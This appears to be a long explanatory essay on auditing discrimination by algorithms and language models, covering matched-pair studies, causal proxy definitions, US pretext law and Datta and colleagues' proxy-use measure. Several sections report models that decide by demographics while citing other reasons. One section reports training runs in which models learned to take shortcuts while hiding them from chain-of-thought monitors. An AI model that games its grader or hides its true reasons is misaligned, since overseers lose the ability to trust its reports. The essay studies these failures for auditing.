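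### Hiring decisions before and after alignment

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 language models on a very large set of paired résumés to measure how much the models rely on demographics and how alignment changes this. Alignment here means the further training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences after it has learned to predict text.

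For each of 177 US occupations, the team generated 100 candidates by drawing skills, education and experience at random from typical ranges for the job, based mostly on public data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote work histories with no names or pronouns. The team then made eight copies of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not. A short block near the top stated these attributes outright. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates for a job.

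The two candidates always came from different profiles, so they differed in qualifications and often in demographics too. The team used a regression to separate the two influences:

log [*P*(choose *i*) / *P*(choose *j*)] = *β* × (difference in demographics) + *δ* × (difference in qualifications) + *λ* × (difference in order)

The full equation has a separate *β* for each of sex, race and disability, and a separate *δ* for each qualification. Each *β* estimates how much the characteristic adds to a candidate's chances against someone with the same qualifications. An ordinary matched pair would show only that race mattered, but this design also lets researchers compare the weight on race with the weight on, say, a year of education.

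Based on estimates across the 20 aligned models, a woman would be chosen over an otherwise equal man about 53 per cent of the time, a Black candidate over a white one 52 per cent, and a disabled candidate over one without a disability 48 per cent. These effects are small for any single decision, but they would add up if many employers used the same models. US law forbids disparate treatment of men and white people too, so it is no defence that the first two effects favour women and Black candidates.

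Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their pre-trained versions to isolate the effect of alignment. The last two columns below divide each effect by the weight those models put on a year of education.

| Characteristic | Effect before alignment | Effect after alignment | In years of education, before | In years of education, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
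| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

After alignment, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty more than doubled. But the pre-trained models had been choosing almost at random, and alignment also raised the weight on every qualification by 235 to 352 per cent. Relative to education, the two advantages hardly changed and the disability penalty fell by nearly half. Relative to other qualifications, the advantages grew by up to about half and the penalty fell by a quarter or more. So the title is right that alignment made demographics decide more of the choices, but this was largely because the models gave more weight to everything on the résumé.

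Wang and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments on human employers, who gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer. The reversal for race is striking, but the comparison is loose. Most employers in the race experiments had to infer race from a name, and they were deciding whether to call someone back, not choosing between two candidates. Few real résumés state the applicant's race, and a model may respond differently when race is stated than when it has to be inferred.

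### Results from one setting may not hold in another

The size of these effects depended on the rest of the application. The advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations. When a résumé showed no work experience, that advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.10 and the disability penalty grew from 0.07 to 0.12.

The same was true of Bertrand and Mullainathan's human employers. Among female applicants for administrative jobs, those with white-sounding names got 60 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. For sales jobs the gap was 22 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. Researchers who had tested only women in sales might have concluded that race didn't matter. The experiment also measured only callbacks, not job offers or wages, and it did not cover jobs found through friends.

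If changing only the forbidden attribute changes a language model's decision, the model relied on that attribute in that case, but a thousand unchanged decisions show only how it handled those cases. Some models have shown bias only when researchers added realistic context, so an auditor has to choose the prompt's wording as well as the jobs to test.

### What else a name reveals

A name can also suggest someone's class, age or religion. If an employer dislikes the name Latonya because it sounds poor, a researcher who changes it to Emily will measure a response to class and may mistake it for a response to race.

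Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check whether employers could have been responding to class rather than race. Among white girls with the first names they used, 91.7 per cent had mothers who had finished high school. The figure for the Black girls' names was 61 per cent, below the 70.2 per cent average for all Black girls, so the names did differ in class as well as race. But if class had driven the callbacks, names associated with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race. Instead, they tended to receive fewer in all four groups, divided by race and sex. Jermaine got more callbacks than Jamal, for example, although Jamals tended to have better-educated mothers. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because each group had only eight or nine names and some names appeared on only about 70 résumés.

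The pair also chose names from babies born between 1974 and 1979, which would have helped keep the applicants' apparent ages similar. An auditor who doesn't check when names were popular could make a 25-year-old applicant seem 70.

Stating race outright, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids these side effects. But it doesn't test whether the model infers race from the clues in an ordinary application, and those inferences make proxy discrimination possible.

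### Can anyone change race alone?

Kohler-Hausmann has a deeper objection that better names would not resolve. She begins with a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. The sketch seems to show the ideal experiment, in which only the man's race changes.

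But in her view no such experiment can isolate race. Race is a system of social meanings with a long history, and it affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them from birth. The idea of a white Eddie Murphy who lived the same life until he entered the shop is incoherent, because if he had been white, his life would have been different.

Nobody can change an applicant's race, but a researcher can change what the employer believes about it, so statisticians have tried studying the decision-maker instead. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this also changes what the rest of the application means. Because of segregation, an employer may assume that a Black applicant's high school diploma comes from a worse school than a white applicant's. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school instead suggests something unusual about the applicant.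 She also imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs in identical skirts, but nobody would say that these two applicants differ only in sex.

*Bostock* raised a similar problem. The majority reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, has treated him worse because of his sex. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that these two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. Although the justices agreed about the facts, they disagreed about which traits to hold constant when comparing the employees.

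Kohler-Hausmann still considers matched-pair studies valuable. She thinks they persuade us because we already believe that Black and white applicants with matching credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the researcher has isolated the effect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) later examined the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives a more modest account of what the experiments do. Someone who didn't get a job last week wants to know whether the employer picked up on her race and held it against her, not whether she would have got the job after a whole life as a member of another race. The researcher can find out by changing a signal of race, such as the name. The names must reliably signal race and not differ in other relevant ways,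 but the researcher doesn't need to change race itself. Weinberger agrees that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves sociology and moral judgment. He also limits the argument to decision-makers who detect someone's race, and sets aside cases like redlining.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends a stronger claim, that race itself can be a cause even if it consists of many social facts. The paper compares race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Both explanations are true, at different levels of detail. Similarly, a researcher can change race by changing some of the lower-level facts that make it up, as long as they specify which ones. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that different choices of facts can lead to different verdicts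 about whether discrimination occurred.

The objection weakens an audit most when the audit finds no difference. If a model rejects Lakisha and accepts Emily on the same résumé, and class and age don't explain it, the model is responding to a sign of race, whatever race ultimately is. If the model treats the two names alike, it may still respond to a historically Black university listed on the résumé. The auditor could change the university too, but would then have to defend treating the two degrees as equivalent, which a bank or employer could reasonably dispute.

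### Changing the proxy instead

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, separate the protected characteristic from its proxies and intervene on a proxy. They write do(*P* = *p*) for an intervention that sets the proxy *P* to the value *p*, regardless of what would normally determine it, and lets everything that depends on the proxy adjust. A score *R* is free of proxy discrimination based on *P* if, for any two values *p* and *p*′,

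Pr(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = Pr(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′))

In words, forcing everyone to have one value of the proxy would produce the same spread of scores as forcing everyone to have another.

Suppose a lender scores homeowners, and the suspected proxy is whether they live in a formerly redlined district. A small causal graph, in which each arrow means "affects", might look like this:

- race → district
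- race → home value
- district → home value
- district → score
- home value → score

Suppose being in the district lowers a home's value by $20,000, and the lender scores people only by the value of their homes. An auditor who changes only the district on the form will find no effect, because the lender doesn't use it. But the lender fails Kilbertus and colleagues' test, because intervening on the district also changes the home's value, and therefore the score.

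Their remedy follows from a little algebra. Let home value be *X* = *αA* + *βP* + *N*, where *A* is race, *P* is 1 inside the district and 0 outside, and *N* is everything else. Let the score be *R* = *λ*₁*P* + *λ*₂*X*. Setting *P* to *p* and substituting for *X* gives

*R* = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂*β*)*p* + *λ*₂(*αA* + *N*)

The district stops mattering only if the first bracket is zero, so *λ*₁ must equal −*λ*₂*β*. The score becomes *λ*₂(*X* − *βP*). With *β* at −$20,000, the lender adds $20,000 to the value of each home in the district before scoring it. This correction uses the district as an input, so an input test that bans proxies would forbid it. The corrected score would also fail a simple matched-pair test, because two people with homes of equal value would get different scores if only one lived in the district.

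The correction does not remove the direct arrow from race to home value. If Black families have cheaper homes because they inherited less money, that still lowers their scores. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, which allows any influence of race that does not pass through a proxy. Their sceptical viewpoint treats every influence of race as suspect unless it passes through something people accept as a legitimate explanation. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. A sceptic would have to decide whether the choice of department is a legitimate explanation.

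The district's effect on home values is a fact about the housing market, so rerunning the lender's model can't measure it. Comparing average prices isn't enough either. If homes in the district are worth $35,000 less on average, some of that gap may come from the direct effect of race on what people can afford. The method therefore depends on having the right causal graph. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) warns that an unmeasured common cause can make a model unfair in practice even though it looked fair in theory.

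The auditor also has to choose the right proxy. If the auditor treats our bank's whole zip code as the proxy, the definition correctly flags the inferred rule, but it misses the masked rule and wrongly flags the unrelated one. The masked rule would approve 50 per cent of applicants whichever zip code they were all put in. The unrelated rule would approve everyone if they were all put in w1 and no one if they were all put in w2. A stricter version of the definition, which compares people with the same other features, flags the masked rule because it treats applicants with high and low interest separately. To avoid flagging the unrelated rule as well, the auditor would have to change only whether an applicant's zip code is one of the white ones, while keeping suburban applicants in the suburbs. The application form has no field for this, so the auditor would have to know how the four zip codes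 divide by race and by distance from the centre before designing the test.

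## Can the reasons a system gives be trusted?

An investigator who doesn't know which features to change can ask the bank why it refused someone. A bank that discriminates has good reason to lie, so American judges have a procedure for testing the answer. Auditors can similarly look for a language model's reasons in its chain of thought.

### How courts test a stated reason

A pretext is a false reason that someone gives to hide the real one. The usual procedure for exposing pretexts comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in St. Louis in a round of layoffs. He accused the company of discrimination and joined a protest in which drivers blocked the roads to the plant. When the company advertised for mechanics the following year, Green applied, and it turned him down because of the protest. The Supreme Court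 set out three steps for such cases:

1. The claimant makes an initial showing. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for its decision.
3. The claimant shows that this reason is a pretext, because it is false or because it was not the real one.

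The initial showing rules out the most common innocent explanations, that the employer had no vacancy or the applicant wasn't qualified. The Court accepted the protest as a legitimate reason, but held that Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext. Evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious would be especially relevant. Green lost when the case went back to the lower courts.

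Under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the employer only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, and the claimant still has to persuade the court. The reason doesn't have to be a good one. An employer who sincerely but wrongly believes that a worker stole from the till hasn't invented a pretext. Claimants therefore look for signs that the employer didn't believe its own explanation. One sign, mentioned in the Stanford AI Lab's guide to discrimination law for machine learning researchers, is that the employer gives different justifications at different times.

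Even if a claimant proves the stated reason is false, the real reason may have nothing to do with race. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a Missouri halfway house said it had fired Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, for breaking rules. The trial judge didn't believe this, but thought Hicks's boss might simply have disliked him. The Supreme Court held by five to four that a court may infer discrimination from a false reason but doesn't have to. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), it added that an initial showing and a false reason can be enough for a jury to find discrimination.

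### What a refusal letter reveals

Courts developed these steps for employment, and many have adapted them to housing and credit. Borrowers, unlike most job applicants, also have a right to know why they were refused. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must normally respond within 30 days, and must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender must name the main factors it actually used, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to repaying a loan. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that this duty also covers complex algorithms, so lenders may not use a model if they can't identify the reasons for its refusals.

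But "the main reason" can be ambiguous even for a simple scorecard. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and refuses an applicant who scores 80:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among applicants who only just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Repayment history | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 25 | 15 |

The official commentary on the credit rule lets the lender compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The applicant falls furthest short on time at the current address in the first comparison, and on income in the second. The lender could send either explanation, and both would be accurate.

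A scorecard gives each factor its own points, but in a neural network the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. As a small example, the bank's masked rule refuses an applicant from b1 who has a high interest in a loan. The bank would have approved the same person with a w1 address, or with a low interest. It could therefore truthfully blame the address, the level of interest or both. The applicant still wouldn't learn that the bank had first sorted the zip codes into white and Black ones, because the letter lists inputs, not what the model computes from them.

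Refusal letters are still useful. An applicant whose letter cites missed payments can check whether there were any, and a false statement would help prove pretext. An investigator with thousands of letters could check whether a lender gives different reasons to Black and white applicants with the same credit record.

### Testing a model's written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought may be better evidence than a refusal letter, because the model writes it while reaching its decision. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read the reasoning of another doing programming tasks. This could be far more effective at catching cheating than watching only the second model's actions and answers.

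But a model's explanation can also leave out what influenced its answer. In an early demonstration from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models began to favour A, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automated search for such omissions in realistic decisions. It uses matched pairs, with one version of a file that contains a concept and one that doesn't, or that contains its opposite. A concept is an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions:

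- **Influence.** Among the pairs where the decision flips, significantly more flips go in one direction than in the other.
- **Silence.** The model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the flipped pairs.

In symbols, let *D* be the set of flipped pairs, and let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the model cites the concept in its reasoning about either version of file *x*, and 0 otherwise. The second condition is then

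(1/|*D*|) Σ *V*(*x*) ≤ 0.3

where the sum runs over the pairs in *D*. Repeating a fact from the file doesn't count as citing it, since the model has to use it to justify the decision.

The search works like this:

1. A language model reads 30 sample files and proposes concepts that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
2. Another model writes the two versions of each file, and a third rejects concepts whose versions differ in other ways too.
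3. The model under test decides the original files. The search drops any concept that it already cites in more than 30 per cent of its responses.
4. The model then decides both versions of about 200 files. The search drops concepts that the model cites too often in flipped pairs, and those that look unlikely to reach significance.
5. The remaining concepts go through further rounds with roughly twice as many files each time.

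Because the search tests dozens of concepts, some would look influential by chance. The team therefore divides the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of concepts tested.

### One debt ratio, two descriptions

For one of its three tasks, the team generated 2,500 loan applications. Religion was one of the concepts tested, so each application had two versions, one from a member of a majority religion and one from a member of a minority religion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved the minority versions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision differed between the two versions.

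One pair of applications differed only by one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude refused one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other, saying that the applicant's general creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion in either response.

A bank that gave these two explanations would have trouble at the third step of a discrimination case, because the importance of the debt ratio changed from one to the other. Someone who saw only one explanation would find nothing wrong, since the debt ratio was accurate and relevant to a loan.

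Arcuschin and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs:

| Model and task | What changed | Reasoning in the refused version | Reasoning in the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | A janitor was Caucasian (refused) or African American (approved) | An income of $156,564 was "exceptionally high for a janitor" and might mean fraud | The same income was a "strong income level" |
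| Gemini 2.5 Flash, university admissions | The applicant was Christopher (refused) or Christina (approved) | A test score of 1130 was a "significant hurdle" | The same score might not be a "fully accurate reflection" of ability |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | The wording was casual (refused) or formal (approved) | Borrowing for a holiday was a "significant red flag" | The applicant's financial strength outweighed that concern |

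One such pair proves little, because the models decided each version only once and any single decision could have flipped by chance. But chance flips should go in both directions about equally often. For religion, a split as uneven as the one the team found would occur by chance about once in a million tries.

### What seven models left out

The team tested seven models, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, on hiring, loans and university admissions. It found 52 unverbalized biases, and every model had at least one. They averaged 3.4 percentage points, and the largest was 6. Many overlap because the search tested some traits in more than one way, such as testing sex by changing names in one case and pronouns in another.

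Every gender bias favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities, much as Wang and colleagues found for sex and race in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence. A man or a white applicant who sued a US employer over such a bias wouldn't need more evidence than other plaintiffs to make the initial showing, as the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

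The paired test is a better guide to the 52 biases than the 95 per cent confidence intervals, which include zero, meaning no effect, for 17 of them. The team calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing and probably makes them too wide.

One of the less expected findings was that QwQ-32B, Alibaba's model, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't call for it. Spanish may have been a proxy for ethnicity. To check whether models favour applicants who speak any extra language, the team ran a follow-up on four other models with Spanish, French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests that the models respond partly to ethnicity, but the follow-up used only 200 pairs for each language and model, and none of the effects passed the team's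 stricter test.

Models may leave a concept out of their stated reasons in one task but cite it in another. Three models favoured fluent English in loan applications without citing it. In hiring, fluent English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in the one model tested, and that model cited it in 79 per cent of responses.

Grok 4.1 Fast, xAI's model, wrote about demographics much more freely than the others. For one concept related to race, it mentioned race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Its admissions responses sometimes openly treated an applicant's background as a reason, arguing that it "adds diversity value". Its loan responses sometimes described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the loan decision did depend on demographics, that statement would be false, which is worse than not mentioning them. But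 the team's definition counts dismissing a concept as citing it, so the search could discard a bias that the model had explicitly denied.

Models trained to reason at length were more open about what influenced their answers in one study but not in another. Chua and Evans found in 2025 that such models acknowledged an artificial hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built on the same base and found that it was no more open about loan decisions. Each model had three unverbalized biases and cited about 97 per cent of the concepts that significantly affected its decisions.

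### What the search can miss, and what it doesn't judge

To test the search, the team told Gemma 3 27B to apply a particular bias and hide it. They did this for 20 concepts in both directions, making 40 hidden biases. The search found 34 and missed six because the model that checks for citations misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the concept. That checker agreed with human readers 84 per cent of the time and tended to err by reporting citations that weren't there, so the search is more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report one that doesn't exist.

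The exact cut-off of 30 per cent isn't very important, since models tended to cite a concept either very rarely or most of the time. The search's limited coverage is a bigger problem. It can't find a concept that nobody proposes, and it looks only for influence that runs in one direction overall. It would miss our bank's masked rule, because swapping white and Black zip codes flips equal numbers of decisions in each direction.

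Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect of a concept on decisions, and they don't say which effects are wrongful. US credit law forbids lenders to consider religion, but no law protects people who write casually, and a lender might defend a preference for fluent English in some circumstances. An auditor still needs one of the legal or philosophical accounts of proxies to decide which findings matter.

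### Punishing the admission

Developers might try to fix a model that writes bad reasons by penalising those reasons in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that did this by accident. The run penalised shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a good grade without properly doing the task, but the penalty also covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

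By the end of the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut had become 26 per cent more common. Counting the words alone would have made the penalty look effective. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

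A law that fined a bank only when a loan file mentioned race would create the same incentive. The bank could avoid the fine by ignoring race, or by continuing to lend by race and leaving it out of the files. The second option would be easier, and regulators would lose evidence like the Federal Housing Administration's manual. Companies that run their bias tests through lawyers respond to a milder version of this incentive.

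Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that it affected about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI investigated an accident of its own and concluded that it probably didn't substantially affect how well people can monitor its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agrees.

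However, reasoning may become untrustworthy even when it is not penalised directly. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained models on toy tasks and penalised them for admitting in their answers that they had cheated. The admissions disappeared from the reasoning too, although the penalty applied only to the answers.

Models aren't always good at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats as reassuring for safety. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the limitation applies to every model.

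### How much an admission or a silence is worth

An admission is usually strong evidence, because a model that ignores religion has little cause to cite it as a reason. The value of silence depends on how often the model mentions a consideration when it does rely on it. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance that a decision depended on some forbidden consideration. Suppose also that a model which ignored the consideration would still cite it 1 per cent of the time. We can then use the rates from Google's run and from Claude's loan decisions to work out what the auditor should believe after reading the reasoning:

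| Source of the rate | How often the model mentions what it relied on | Chance of reliance after an admission | Chance of reliance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's run, at the start | 88.8% | 99% | 10% |
| Google's run, at the end | 63.6% | 98% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, religion in loans | 12.4% | 93% | 47% |

These figures are rough, partly because some of Claude's decisions will have flipped by chance. Still, an admission is convincing in all three cases, while Claude's silence about religion barely changes the auditor's opinion. Silence was fairly good evidence at the start of Google's run, but only because the model then mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts. An auditor can't learn that rate from the written reasoning alone. The auditor needs a matched-pair test, or another outside check, to find the cases where the model relied on something without mentioning it.

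## Can reliance on a proxy be defined exactly and found in a program?

An auditor may not be able to distinguish the bank's masked rule from its unrelated rule using inputs, outcomes and stated reasons. A matched-pair test distinguishes them only if the auditor picks the right swap. An investigator who can read the rule could instead look for the step where the bank works out an applicant's race. Datta and colleagues turned this idea into a definition that a computer can check.

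### Splitting a program in two

The definition divides a program into two pieces. The first computes an intermediate result from the applicant's file. The second takes that result and the rest of the file, and makes the decision. The masked rule could look like this as a program:

- If the zip code is b1 or b2, approve applicants with low interest.
- Otherwise, approve applicants with high interest.

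Here the first piece could be the test "zip code is b1 or b2", and the second could be everything the program does after that test. The program has proxy use of race if it can be split so that the first piece's result is strongly associated with race and changing that result changes the decision.

Datta and colleagues measure association between an intermediate result *X* and race *Z* as

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

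*H* is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once we know *Z*, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about the two together. *d* is 1 if *X* and *Z* each determine the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The formula equals the mutual information in Swisher's proposal divided by *H*(*X*, *Z*).

To measure influence, take two applicants at random, *x* and *x*′. Give the first applicant the second one's intermediate result, leave the rest of the file alone, and see whether the decision flips. With *p*₁ for the first piece of the program and *p*₂ for the second, influence is

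*ι* = Pr[ *p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x*)) ≠ *p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x*′)) ]

In the masked rule, the result of "zip code is b1 or b2" corresponds exactly to race, so the association is 1. Two random applicants have different results half the time, and swapping different results always flips the decision, so the influence is 0.5. That is the maximum influence for a yes-or-no result that divides the applicants evenly.

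| Rule | Intermediate result | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Race | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inferred | Zip code is w1 or w2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Masked | Zip code is b1 or b2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | Zip code is w1 or b1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | Zip code is w1 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated | The zip code itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the unrelated rule, the test that settles the decision has no association with race, but it contains the smaller test "zip code is w1", which is true only of white applicants. Knowing race leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the smaller test, and knowing that test's result leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about race. The total uncertainty about both is 1.5 bits, so their association is 1 − (0.5 + 0.69)/1.5, or about 0.21.

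The influence is the probability that a swap changes an applicant's loan decision. A quarter of applicants live in w1, and they lose their loan if they receive someone else's "no", which happens three times in four. Half live in w2 or b2, and they gain a loan if they receive a "yes", which happens one time in four. People in b1 get a loan with either answer. The influence is therefore ¼ × ¾ + ½ × ¼, or about 0.31.

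An investigator who objects only to associations above 0.5 will find proxy use in every rule except the unrelated one. An investigator who sets both thresholds at 0.2 will find it in all four.

### Prediction in both directions

The association formula measures both how well the intermediate result predicts race and how well race predicts the intermediate result. A stand-in for race only needs to predict race, but almost any model's data, taken together, will do that if there are enough inputs. Datta and colleagues counted both directions so that their definition would pick out the part of the data that corresponds to race without flagging all of it. The zip code itself scores only 0.5 because it also contains information unrelated to race, such as whether the applicant lives in the suburbs.

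Tschantz finds this counterintuitive. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals the user's sex. But the number is a weak proxy by this measure, because knowing someone's sex hardly helps to guess their locker. In correspondence that Tschantz reports, Datta and colleagues replied that the program would first have to work out the locker room from the number, and the room is a proxy.

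Even a perfect match in both directions may be innocent, as with Tschantz's sickle cell test. For example, a program could sensibly use which locker room someone uses to predict which exit they will leave by.

### Choosing the thresholds

A cut-off that works in one city may fail in another. Suppose that in a second city each of the bank's zip codes is 90 per cent one race instead of 100. The association of "zip code is b1 or b2" with race falls from 1 to 0.36. An investigator with a cut-off of 0.4 would flag the unrelated rule in the first city, because of the zip code itself, and miss the masked rule in the second.

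Rare results also have low association scores, even when they reveal a great deal. Datta and colleagues analysed promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city had refused to promote anyone because too few minority candidates qualified, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for candidates who sued over the refusal. In the data, every candidate who qualified for promotion to lieutenant was white. But most candidates didn't qualify, and failing to qualify was a weak indicator of race. The two branches of the promotion rule, for lieutenants and captains, had associations of only 0.051 and 0.060. A threshold low enough to catch them would also catch the harmless "zip code is w1".

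Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a different measure for this reason. Sharma works at the lender Upstart, though the paper gives a personal view. Suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 applicants attended a college where every student is Black, and half of all applicants are Black. Attendance has an association with race of about 0.02, yet a model could use it to single out those 20 people. Sharma's test looks for the value, or range of values, of a feature with the highest share of group members, and compares that share with a threshold

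*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

where *π* is the group's share of all applicants. *B* is the strength of evidence required, meaning how many times more common the value must be among members than among everyone else. A flat requirement of 95 per cent membership would demand a *B* of 19 for a group that makes up half of applicants, but 614 for a group that makes up 3 per cent. Keeping *B* at 19 for both groups lowers the smaller group's threshold to 37 per cent.

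This is fairer to small groups, but it measures only proxy capacity. Sharma's test would flag the zip code under the unrelated rule at any threshold, because everyone in w1 is white. Someone also has to choose *B*, and Sharma quotes an earlier finding that regulators offer "no concrete, crispy, guidance". Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, would have courts compare the available tools and prefer the one with the weakest total proxy power. Lawmakers could then develop caps as they learn more, but until they do, an auditor who picks a threshold is making a legal choice that no legislature has made.

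### Why inputs and outputs can't settle the question

The definition depends on how someone wrote the program, which is a nuisance. It would be simpler to define proxy use from a model's inputs and outputs alone, since an auditor could then ignore the code. Datta and colleagues proved that no such definition can have four properties that all seem reasonable:

- **Explicit use.** If changing an applicant's race alone can change the decision, the model uses race.
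- **Preprocessing.** If a model uses race, it still does after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation from the others that always gives the same value for real applicants.
- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that never affects the decision makes no difference to whether the model uses race.
- **Independence.** If a model's inputs carry no information about race, the model doesn't use race.

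The proof uses three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Let *Y* be 1 for high interest in a loan and 0 for low interest, and let *Z* be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. At our bank, *Y* and *Z* are independent, and each is 1 for half the applicants. Let *U* = *Y* xor *Z*, where "xor" gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. *U* is also the masked rule's decision, with 1 for approval.

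Now suppose the bank has each applicant's *U* on file from the old masked rule. It adopts a new rule, *U* xor *Z*, that follows the old decision for white applicants and reverses it for Black ones.

| Applicants | Interest *Y* | Race *Z* | Old decision *U* | New decision *U* xor *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, high interest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White, low interest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, high interest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
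| Black, low interest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contradiction takes five steps:

1. Changing *Z* alone changes *U* xor *Z*, so the new rule uses race (explicit use).
2. Give the model *Y* as an extra input that it ignores. It still uses race (dummy).
3. Race always equals *Y* xor *U*, so replace *Z* with that calculation. The model still uses race (preprocessing). But its decision is now *U* xor (*Y* xor *U*), and the two *U*s cancel to leave *Y*.
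4. *U* no longer affects the decision, so remove it. The model still uses race (dummy).
5. The model now simply approves everyone with high interest. Interest is independent of race, so the model doesn't use race (independence).

The full proof in Datta and colleagues' privacy paper replaces the other input instead of the protected one, but it uses the same properties in the same order.

A program that computes *U* xor (*Y* xor *U*) works out each applicant's race and then cancels it, while a program that returns *Y* never works out race. Both give the same decision for every combination of inputs, so no experiment on the inputs could tell them apart.

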